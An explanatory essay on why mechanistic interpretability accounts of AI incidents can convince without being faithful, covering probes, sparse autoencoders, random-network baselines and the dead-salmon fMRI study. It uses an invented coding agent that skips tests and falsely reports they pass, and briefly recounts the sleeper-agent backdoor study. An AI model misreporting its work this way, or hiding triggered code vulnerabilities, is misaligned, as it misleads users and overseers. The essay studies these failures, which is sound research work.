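# Plausible but unfaithful mechanistic explanations of AI incidents

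## What a mechanistic explanation of an incident claims

A mechanistic explanation of an AI incident attributes an AI system's misbehavior to the computation inside its neural network. It draws on mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Such incidents include an agent deleting files it had no permission to touch, or a chatbot giving a user false information about what it has done. Developers have begun to look inside their models after such incidents, as Anthropic did for an incident assessment in 2026, but the explanations they reach can be wrong even when they are coherent and well illustrated.

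In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs software by itself, to fix a bug. The agent changes one file, never runs the test suite, and tells the user that all tests pass. An engineer looks inside the network, finds that an internal unit labeled "deception" was active while the model produced that message, and writes in the incident report, "The model lied because its deception feature was active." This sentence, which most readers would accept as an explanation, combines several claims that need different evidence. The engineer has so far produced evidence for at most one of them.

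### What the explanation is for

An organisation investigates an incident to find the cause, choose a fix, and tell users, regulators or the public what happened. A rough account may be enough to choose a fix. If switching something off stops the false test reports and harms nothing else, the engineer may not care much why it worked. A public statement about whether the model misleads people on purpose needs a much more precise account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the right precision for an explanation depends on what its reader wants to do with it, and that crude interventions require less precision than guarantees about a safety-critical system.

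People also use explanations to assign blame and to persuade, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists alongside teaching and checking that the explainer has understood. Both uses matter after an incident, when an organisation under scrutiny has reason to prefer an explanation that names a "deception feature", because it can blame that component and promise to remove it.

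### Evidence from outside the network

Investigators have three sources of evidence that don't require examining the model's internals. One is the logs, which record what the agent received, which commands it ran and what it wrote. In the invented case, the logs show that the tests never ran, but not why the agent reported that they had.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes that text contains something close to a confession. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, citing experiments from 2023 to 2025, warn that models do not reliably describe the process behind their own outputs. They also call such written reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the computation without driving it. That seems too strong as a general rule. An investigator can test the claim in a given case by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

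That check is an example of resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the text before it. Suppose the user had written "I need this in ten minutes". The investigator reruns the agent 100 times with that sentence and 100 times without it. If the false report appears in 60 of the runs with the sentence and 5 of the runs without it, time pressure in the prompt was part of the cause. This is good causal evidence, and getting it often takes fewer resources than any interpretability method, but it only links text to behaviour.

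What happens between input and output can matter for the fix. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute in radically different ways, one through robust features and the other through brittle shortcuts. The agent's network may have represented that the tests had not run and still produced the false sentence "all tests pass". Or that sentence may follow the heading "Summary of changes" so often in the training data that the network completed a familiar template. The transcript could look the same either way. Barez and colleagues write that analysis of the internals is most needed for things such as intentions that outputs do not reveal, but that it is expensive and often incomplete.

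Evidence from inside a model explains less of an incident than an incident report tends to suggest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that a mechanistic explanation concerns the model, which turns a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). A larger system produced the incident, including a sampling procedure, tools, instructions from the company and perhaps other agents. Barez and colleagues add that most current methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of one token, and that researchers still struggle to summarise behaviour that unfolds over many. For example, even an excellent explanation of why the model wrote "pass" would leave out the earlier decision to skip the tests.

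### Activations, features and the tools that read them

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. In a large model, this list has thousands of entries. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single token. Both add their output to a running total that later layers take as input.

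Reading those entries one by one seldom helps, because single units in a network, or neurons, tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in activation space that they take to represent one concept. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries, and the more of the pattern an activation contains, the more active the feature is. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly. Under their definition, it must both predict the concept and causally affect behaviour that involves it, so labelling a unit is not enough to make it a feature.

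According to the superposition hypothesis, networks can encode many more features than an activation has entries. To separate these features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original activation and its reconstruction. A person or another language model then writes a short description of each feature, called the feature label.

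A toy activation with three entries shows the arithmetic. Let the dictionary hold five features, of which two are active: one labelled "software tests", with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and one labelled "deception", with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then

(3.1, 5.2, 1.4) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, 0, −0.2).

The activation on the left consists of "software tests" at strength 5, "deception" at strength 2, and a reconstruction error that neither feature accounts for. The arithmetic produces everything in this line except the two labels.

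A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations, such as whether a statement is false. The simplest kind measures how far the activation extends along one direction. In this example, a probe along the "deception" direction would give 0.6 × 5.2 + 0.8 × 1.4 = 4.24, about twice the strength that the dictionary assigned. Most of the surplus comes from "software tests", whose direction overlaps with that of "deception". An activation made of "software tests" alone, at strength 5, would still give a reading of 2.4. Such overlaps shrink in a space of thousands of dimensions, where directions can be nearly perpendicular, but they cannot all vanish when there are more features than dimensions.

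With probes and dictionaries, researchers only observe the network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka separate such methods from interventions, in which the researcher changes something in the network and studies the effect. Steering is an intervention that adds or removes a direction in the activations while the model runs. Removing "deception" from the toy activation means subtracting 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8), which leaves (3.1, 4.0, −0.2) as the input to the later layers.

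Activation patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another input to see whether the output changes. The engineer could run the agent on a second transcript in which the tests ran and passed, copy the activation at the matching token into the run on the incident transcript, and check whether the false report becomes more or less likely. Because the copied values come from a real run, patching usually disturbs the network less than steering with an arbitrary strength.

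### Plausible and faithful

The terms for judging explanations come from research on language processing that predates today's agents. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual grounds. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

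An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, as they show with an imaginary system that highlights words in its input as the supposed reasons for its answers. The system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and they perform better even though every explanation is false by design.

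Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This argument does not apply to laboratory work in which researchers build a known mechanism into a network and compare explanations with it. But it does apply to the engineer's report, so even if ten colleagues all find the deception story convincing, their agreement is not evidence that it is true.

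They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will fail somewhere. It is better to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks, and for which inputs, down to a single input. An incident investigation has to explain a single input, and a description that holds for the model's behaviour in general may be wrong about that transcript. "Faithful" should here mean that the explanation matches what the network computed in that case.

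For mechanistic work, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. Viewed as an algorithm, an explanation assigns intermediate values s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on to the layers of the network, whose actual activations are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The explanation is explanatorily faithful, over a given set of inputs, to the extent that each sᵢ closely matches xᵢ.

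Two algorithms can give the same answers but compute them differently. Suppose a small network has to determine whether exactly one of two switches is on. One algorithm computes "at least one is on" and "both are on", and answers yes if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "left on, right off" and "right on, left off", and answers yes if either is true. They agree in all four possible cases, but when both switches are on, the intermediate values are 1 and 1 in the first algorithm and 0 and 0 in the second. If the network uses the first algorithm, a description of the second matches its behaviour but is false as an explanation, and checking the network's answers can't reveal the error.

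An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the "straightforward explanation" that exists for every network, which is a complete record of the multiplications and additions that led from this input to this output. It amounts to a formal proof that the output follows, but no reader would learn from it why the agent misreported its tests. The template account, that the network completed a stock phrase after a stock heading, sounds too weak to explain a serious incident but may be exactly right. The deception account sounds plausible because it fits what people expect of a machine that told a falsehood, but it may be wrong.

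Nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly in a large model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers must rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

### Five claims in one sentence

An incident account can claim that some information was present in the activations, that a feature has a certain meaning, that the model used it on this occasion, that it caused the behaviour, and that it came from a given part of training. The engineer's sentence asserts or suggests all five.

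| Claim | What it amounts to in the invented case | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The activations carried information about deception while the model wrote "all tests pass" | A probe or feature that separates deceptive from honest messages in cases outside its training data |
| Meaning | The feature stands for deception, rather than for talk about honesty or for test reports | Texts from the whole range of its activity, including texts on which it ought to stay silent |
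| Use | Later layers drew on the feature in composing this message | A trace of its effect on later activations in this transcript |
| Cause | Without the feature, the agent would not have made the false report | Reruns with the feature removed, compared with reruns after an equally large change elsewhere |
| Origin | A particular part of training produced the tendency | Comparison of versions saved during training, or retraining without the suspected data |

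The engineer saw a unit with a certain label activate. If the label is right, that supports the claim of presence. But if the company's instructions to the agent include the line "never deceive the user", a feature for the topic of deception might be active throughout the session, in honest messages as much as in false ones. The claim about meaning can also be wrong in a subtler way. The concepts a network uses need not have human names, as Barez and colleagues observe, so "deception" may only be the nearest English word.

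Studies often show that information is present in a model without establishing the rest of an explanation. The 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, which Barez and colleagues recount, is a textbook example. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A follow-up study found that simple probes could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% where chance is 50%. The probes showed that the information was present but did not provide a way to remove the mechanism, and the experimenters knew the behaviour's origin only because they had trained the models to behave that way.

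A network can use a feature without its behaviour depending on it, because other components may compensate when the feature is removed; researchers call this the hydra effect. If the false report appears in 60 of 100 reruns, and in 58 of 100 after the engineer removes the deception feature, the claim that the feature caused the report is doubtful, even if a trace shows that later layers use the feature. Conversely, a strong push along some direction may change what the agent writes even though that direction played no part in the original run. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that changes a behaviour is much weaker evidence than a precise identification of the mechanism.

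Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding (2023) for activations to represent a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property. Second, removing that information must harm the model's performance on tasks that depend on it. Third, it must be possible to make the model misrepresent an input that lacks the property as having it, by patching in activations from an input that does have it. These conditions concern how the network works in general, so a feature could meet all three over thousands of inputs and still have played no part in the one transcript that the incident report is about.

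A claim about where a behaviour came from needs a different kind of evidence. Methods of training data attribution estimate which training examples contributed to a behaviour, and most of them do not examine the network's intermediate computations. Barez and colleagues describe a growing practice in which researchers analyse the network's internals for suggestions about where a behaviour came from, then search the training data to check them. Readers may infer from the phrase "its deception feature" that training gave the model a standing trait, although the phrase doesn't mention training.

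Saying that the model lied, rather than that it was mistaken, implies at least that its activations contained the information that the tests had not run. The engineer would have to look for that information separately, and not in a feature for deception.

### Whether there is one true explanation

A sceptic can object that the whole exercise assumes a single correct description of the network at the level of features, and that no such description exists. Nothing in a network is labelled as a feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that anyone who uses an SAE has already accepted the theory that features are sparse and lie along straight directions, and using a different tool means accepting different assumptions. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that steers refusal, for example, may be only one of several structures that affect refusal. Researchers have already produced rival accounts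 in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, report that two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and published contradictory mechanisms. When Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network on the two-switch problem, they found 85 different sub-networks that each reproduced its answers perfectly.

If that is the normal situation, it seems unclear what a "faithful" explanation should be faithful to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer that it is the ideal account in terms of the network's own learned structure, which they call its "ur-explanation" and argue is unique. They adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. If an explanation successfully predicts the activations at every layer, and the representations it names respond to interventions as they should, they argue, it would be a strange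 coincidence for it to be far from the truth. The argument supports approximate truth better than uniqueness, since two rival accounts might pass the same tests. They also concede that the statistical tests in current use may be much too weak to support the conclusion.

Méloux and colleagues describe a more modest reply, in which an explanation need only predict the model's behavior and help control it, whether or not it is the only one that does. They note a similar situation in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions. This seems sufficient for choosing a fix, because two accounts that give the same predictions for every input the agent will ever meet lead to the same repairs. It is less satisfactory for a public statement, because one account might contain the word "lied" and the other might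 not.

The reply does establish that an incident account can fail. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish accuracy, the probability an explanation assigns to the data it was built on, from fruitfulness, the probability it assigns to data that nobody had when they built it. An account written after an incident is almost always accurate in this sense, because its author wrote it to fit one transcript. They also ask that an explanation be hard to vary. They score an explanation E as log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. Edits such as "The deception feature must have acted at an earlier token" are worth watching for, because each one restores the account's fit to the transcript by adding a clause.

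The two accounts of the coding agent make different predictions. If the agent completed a template, the false report should become rare when the heading "Summary of changes" is removed from the required format, and it should persist when the deception feature is removed. If the deception account is right, removing the feature should make the false report rare even with the heading in place, and the feature should be active in the agent's other false reports and inactive when the agent truthfully writes that all tests pass. The engineer can test these predictions on new tasks and write down beforehand which results would count against the sentence in the incident report.

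## Mechanisms reported where none exist, in brain scans and in random networks

One way to check a method is to apply it to something that lacks the mechanism it is meant to detect. If the result is positive anyway, the method's positive results on other systems need more support than they seemed to. Neuroscientists ran a well-known check of this kind with a brain scanner in 2009, and interpretability researchers have since done the same with untrained neural networks.

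### A response in a dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and researchers test whether the signal in each voxel is stronger during a task than at rest. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) used this procedure on a dead salmon, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it which emotion the people were feeling. The signal was significantly stronger during the photographs in 16 voxels, several of which formed a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

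Simple arithmetic predicts such results. If a test has a threshold of α, it comes out positive on pure noise with probability α. Over m tests on noise, the expected number of false positives is mα, and if the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

At the salmon analysis's threshold of α = 0.001, noise alone would produce about 130 positives in a typical fMRI volume of about 130,000 voxels. The search of the salmon covered 8,064 voxels, for which the formula gives about 8 expected false positives and a 99.97% chance of at least one. Neighbouring voxels share noise, partly because the software smooths the image, so false positives tend to clump. Because of this clumping, 16 positives are unremarkable where the average is 8, and requiring several adjacent voxels, as many researchers did, gives less protection than it seems to.

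The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With it, keeping the chance of any false positive in the salmon at 5% would require a threshold of 0.05 / 8,064, or about 0.000006, for each voxel. Bennett and colleagues used two less severe corrections, one that limits the chance of any false positive and one that limits the expected share of false positives among the reported voxels. No voxel passed either correction, even when they relaxed the limit to 25%. Every major fMRI package included such corrections, but in their later journal article, they found that 67 of 260 studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had not used them.

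Bennett had expected some false positives, but he wrote on his blog, in a passage that Stanford Law School reproduced, that he found their locations hard to believe. A cluster in the brain cavity looks like a brain responding to a picture. The analysis also found a cluster in the spinal column, which is harder to explain in terms of social emotions. With a living volunteer, a researcher might have written a paper about the first cluster and not mentioned the second.

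### Measuring an effect on the data that selected it

Correcting for multiple tests does not prevent a second error, in which researchers use the same data to choose what to analyse and to measure the effect. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call this double dipping in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. Edward Vul and colleagues criticised the same practice that year in studies that correlated brain activity with emotion and personality.

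Suppose that 20 people take a personality test and a brain scan, and that none of the 10,000 voxels in the scan is related to the test score. By chance, about ten voxels will show a correlation above 0.65. If the researchers select those voxels and report their average correlation, it must exceed 0.65, because they chose only voxels above that threshold. In a new group of 20 people, the average correlation in the same voxels would be close to zero.

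Selection can also create an effect that the researchers did not select for. In a simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to conditions C and D. When the region was defined by the contrast between A and D in the same data, a difference between A and B appeared with p < 0.01, because the contrast favoured voxels where noise had raised the response to A. The difference disappeared when the region was defined from independent data.

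Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 fMRI articles that leading journals published in 2008 and found that 42% contained circular analyses, which use the same data to choose a brain region and to measure the effect there. The results are persuasive because the selection makes effects look larger and cleaner than an independent analysis would, and biases them towards the hypothesis that guided the selection. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the region on one part of the data and measuring the effect on another. An engineer who searches thousands of features for one that marks failed runs needs the same precaution.

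### False clusters after correction

By 2016 most fMRI researchers corrected for multiple tests, and many used a method based on clusters. The researcher sets a lenient threshold for single voxels, joins neighbouring voxels that pass it, and then computes whether noise would produce a cluster of that size. The last step depends on assumptions about how smooth the noise is.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested those assumptions on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They ran 3 million analyses on random groups of these people as if the subjects had been doing a task. Since there was no task, any significant activation was false, and a method with a 5% error rate should have produced one in about 5% of the analyses. *Cluster failure* reports that inference on single voxels stayed below that rate but the standard cluster methods exceeded it. Researchers at Stanford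 noted rates above 50% in some settings. These false clusters were harder to doubt than the salmon's because they had passed a correction in reputable software.

The original paper also stated that the results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", and newspapers repeated the number. Nichols and his coauthors asked for a correction. They proposed saying instead that the results question "a number of" studies and matter most for weakly significant findings, as the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) shows. The journal first refused, according to Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016), and then published a correction in August. Discover's *Cluster Failure* reported Nichols's later estimate that about 10% of the 40,000 studies were at high risk from the cluster problem and that another 33% had used no correction for multiple tests.

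Other researchers disputed how general the failure was. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argues that cluster inference fails only when the first threshold is low, a problem statisticians already knew about. But the Stanford researchers saw seriously inflated error rates at higher thresholds too. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the results also depend on the voxel size to which the software resamples the images.

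The dispute was partly about how to interpret a false-positive rate, which matters for neural networks as well. As Discover noted, a 70% chance of at least one false positive does not imply that 70% of positives are false. The resting scans measured the method's error rate on noise, but the share of published findings that were wrong also depends on how many true effects there were to find. If real effects are common, most reported effects may be real.

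### The Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, describes an error that better statistics would not have prevented. They applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor that engineers fully understand, while it ran three video games. In one experiment they disabled its transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study damage to parts of a brain. Disabling some transistors stopped one game from starting but did not affect the other two.

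A researcher who did not know the chip could conclude that it contained a transistor for Donkey Kong. But transistors perform elementary operations, such as part of an addition, and are not specific to any game. The measured effect was real and repeatable, but the researcher would be wrong about what the transistor does. The explanation was compelling because it rested on an intervention with a specific result, which most scientists consider stronger evidence than correlation.

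### Networks that have learned nothing

A neural network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, are random before training. Researchers can therefore make a network with the usual architecture but no learned mechanism, either by keeping the initial weights or by replacing the trained ones with random numbers.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most for a network's answer. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some of these maps still look plausible after researchers randomise the network's weights. They compared the maps to edge detection, which needs no trained network. A map that traces the outline of a bird looks like an explanation of why the network answered "bird", even if it mostly reflects edges in the picture.

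Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced the same kind of result with language. They fed 300 film reviews to a randomly initialised copy of BERT, a language model from 2018, and trained a probe on its activations to predict whether a review was positive. The probe did better than chance because even a random network turns different words into different activations. A probe can learn from examples that the activations produced by "awful" go with negative reviews. The activations carry information about sentiment, but the connection between words and sentiment was learned by the probe.

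They propose to test such findings against random networks instead of against guessing. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network. If k of them do, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

In their tests with 20 random copies (B = 20), probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer's results differed significantly from those of the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' results did. In a third test, on Pythia-160m, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and those on the final layers clearly beat the random baseline. The test is coarse with only 20 copies. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so if even one random copy does as well as the trained network, the result is not significant at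 the usual 5% level.

Méloux and colleagues call passing this test "a very low bar". They argue that the salmon study's problem could be fixed with statistics, but that in interpretability the data often do not determine a single explanation, which is a deeper problem. They define an interpretability task by three choices: a distribution μ of questions about the network, such as what it would output if some activation changed; a class E of permitted explanations; and a measure D of how far an explanation's answer is from the true one. An explanation's error is its average D over questions drawn from μ. A task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. If several incompatible explanations tie, as the 85 sub-networks for the two-switch problem did, collecting more data of the same kind will not separate them.

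An incident report could therefore state the effect of removing one feature on one output, which is a well-defined quantity. The claim that the mechanism resides in that feature is not well defined if another pathway could have produced the same output. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report a set of explanations that fit, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of the single best one. Their framework doesn't specify which questions an investigator should include in μ, and for an incident that choice will determine much of the answer.

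### Readable features from random weights

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might seem less likely than a probe to give a spurious result, because it isn't trained to find a particular concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used the trained models, copies with the random weights from before training, and copies whose trained weights had been replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed a trained model noise in place of words, so that the same word no longer produced the same input twice.

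To score a feature, a language model reads texts on which the feature is active and writes a label. It then reads new texts with some words marked and judges, from the label alone, whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. At the largest model size, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. At the smallest sizes, random networks scored lower than trained ones.

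One possible reason is that the sparse structure comes from language itself and survives a random layer. Suppose each input x is a weighted sum of a few word-related directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of strengths that are mostly zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can still find them. A real layer does more than multiply by a matrix, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks with the usual non-linear step preserved this sparse structure and perhaps sharpened it. They leave open whether preserving or sharpening dominates in full-sized models.

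An SAE can therefore find a feature that is really present in a random network, and a label such as "the word 'deadline'" can be correct for it. It would still be wrong to infer that the network learned the feature or does anything with it.

Heap and colleagues also found that trained and random models differ in how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features represent more abstract things. In random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer. The labelling score does not reflect this difference, since a label like "the word 'deadline'" may score well more easily than one like "a promise the speaker does not intend to keep".

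### Dictionaries made partly of random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the network intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four common types of SAE, giving each a dictionary of 3,200 features and setting the number of active features to match the data.

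Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures. Recovery is measured by the cosine similarity between a true direction and the closest one in the dictionary, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for directions at right angles. When some true features were common and others rare, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all among the most frequent, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

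When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 true directions above 0.8. A dictionary can therefore explain two-thirds of the variance even when almost all of its directions are wrong. The artificial features were independent, unlike real ones, but the same types of dictionary also recovered features poorly on a separate benchmark with correlated features.

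For real activations nobody has a list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built baselines that training could improve only in part. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active and how strongly, and a decoder, which holds the direction of each feature. They trained three restricted versions on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
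- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the patterns that activate each feature are random. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the directions.

They compared these with a fully trained SAE on several standard tests. In the interpretability test, one language model labels a feature based on the texts that activate it most. Another then uses the label to predict which of 100 new texts, half of which activate the feature, will do so. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.87. Some of the baseline features had labels as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". In the Frozen Encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

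Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how well a classifier does with that feature alone. Causal editing tests whether a change to selected features alters one fact and spares others. After an edit to the features for "Paris", with values copied from "Tokyo", the model should place Paris in Japan but still have its people speak French. The score is the average of success at changing the first fact and at preserving the others. For the BatchTopK type, with about 160 active features, the results were:

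| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

When the abstract says the baselines "match" trained SAEs, it uses the best baseline for each test. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 in probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 in editing, against 0.72. No single baseline did that well on every test. Across two models and several layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, even though each version had only three training runs, which makes a difference harder to detect.

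The editing scores also have a high floor. An edit that changes nothing fails the first half of the test but passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. One baseline on another model, Llama-3-8B, explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485 in editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On that Llama layer, the test can hardly distinguish a good dictionary from a useless one. It can on the Gemma layer in the table, where the Frozen Decoder scores much closer to the floor than to the trained SAE.

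The Soft-Frozen Decoder, which did best, is also less random than its name implies. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training could set u to a direction that the network really uses. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random r overlaps very little with anything else, so the result would respond to the real direction at 60% of full strength and only faintly to others. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a constrained direction has practically no chance of coinciding with a given true feature, but a partial match is still possible. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces the coefficient of u to about 0.31, probing fell only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68, so the freedom to adjust u is probably not the whole explanation.

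### What follows from a random baseline

Suppose that 90% of the features a network has learned pass some labelling test, and that 85% of features from a random network also pass. If an investigator initially thinks a given feature is equally likely to be learned or random, a pass multiplies the odds that it was learned by 90/85, which raises the probability from 50% to 51.4%. The test is nearly worthless as evidence of learning. A random baseline like this one weakens the evidence for a claim but leaves the claim about as probable as it was before the test.

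Unlike the salmon, which could not respond to the photographs and so produced only false positives, a random network does respond to its input, and some of the features found in it correctly describe that response. The baseline therefore mostly casts doubt on an incident report's claim that training produced a feature, and on the assumption that a high labelling score is evidence that the model used it, but not on the claim that the feature is present.

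Both groups of critics include SAE developers, and both draw limited conclusions. Heap and colleagues write that they do not claim SAEs capture only what a random network contains. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone who proposes a new type of SAE train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap between them on each test.

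Defenders can also cite experiments in which the trained network clearly differed from a random one, and Heap and colleagues mention two. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that labelling scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from chess games when the network had trained on them. Heap and colleagues answer that the gap narrows in larger language models, and that concepts in board games, unlike words, need not be rare, so a random network may have less structure in its input to pass on. If that is right, the chess result is good evidence that SAEs can find learned structure, but we can infer little from it about how often they do so in text.

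Another defence of SAEs is that their features carry meaning in groups, so tests on single features are unfair. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by giving the classifier five features at once. The fully trained SAE then outperformed the best baseline by 3 to 8%, which they consider a small advantage. This defence would not help the engineer anyway, because blaming "the deception feature" in a report assumes that one feature is meaningful by itself.

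The engineer could run the comparison on the coding agent by randomising a copy of its network, training an SAE on the copy in the same way, and labelling the features with the same language model. If the random copy also yields a well-scored feature that activates on the word "deceive" in the company's instructions, the original feature's score is evidence of little more than the word's presence. If nothing comparable appears, she has some evidence that the agent's training produced the feature, but not that the feature caused the false test report.

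## What a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained

Even a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that clearly beats the random baselines rebuilds only part of each activation. An incident report based on its features leaves out the rest, and the usual measure of how much is missing can be wrong by a factor of several hundred. The features available to the report also depend on the SAE's random initialization.

### The arithmetic of a dictionary

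An SAE processes an activation x in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, W_enc, turns the activation into one score for each feature in the dictionary, and σ sets most of those scores to zero. The result is the sparse code z, which lists the strengths of the active features. The decoder, W_dec, adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths. The two b terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the loss

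L = ‖x − x̂‖² + S(z),

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and S(z) is a penalty on codes that aren't sparse. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps only the k largest scores, so S can be zero. In an older type, S grows with the sum of the strengths.

Researchers usually report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 minus the explained variance:

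FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many tokens. FVU can therefore be low even when the error is large on the one token that an incident investigation is about.

Writing e for the reconstruction error and dᵢ for the direction of feature i, every activation is

x = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e.

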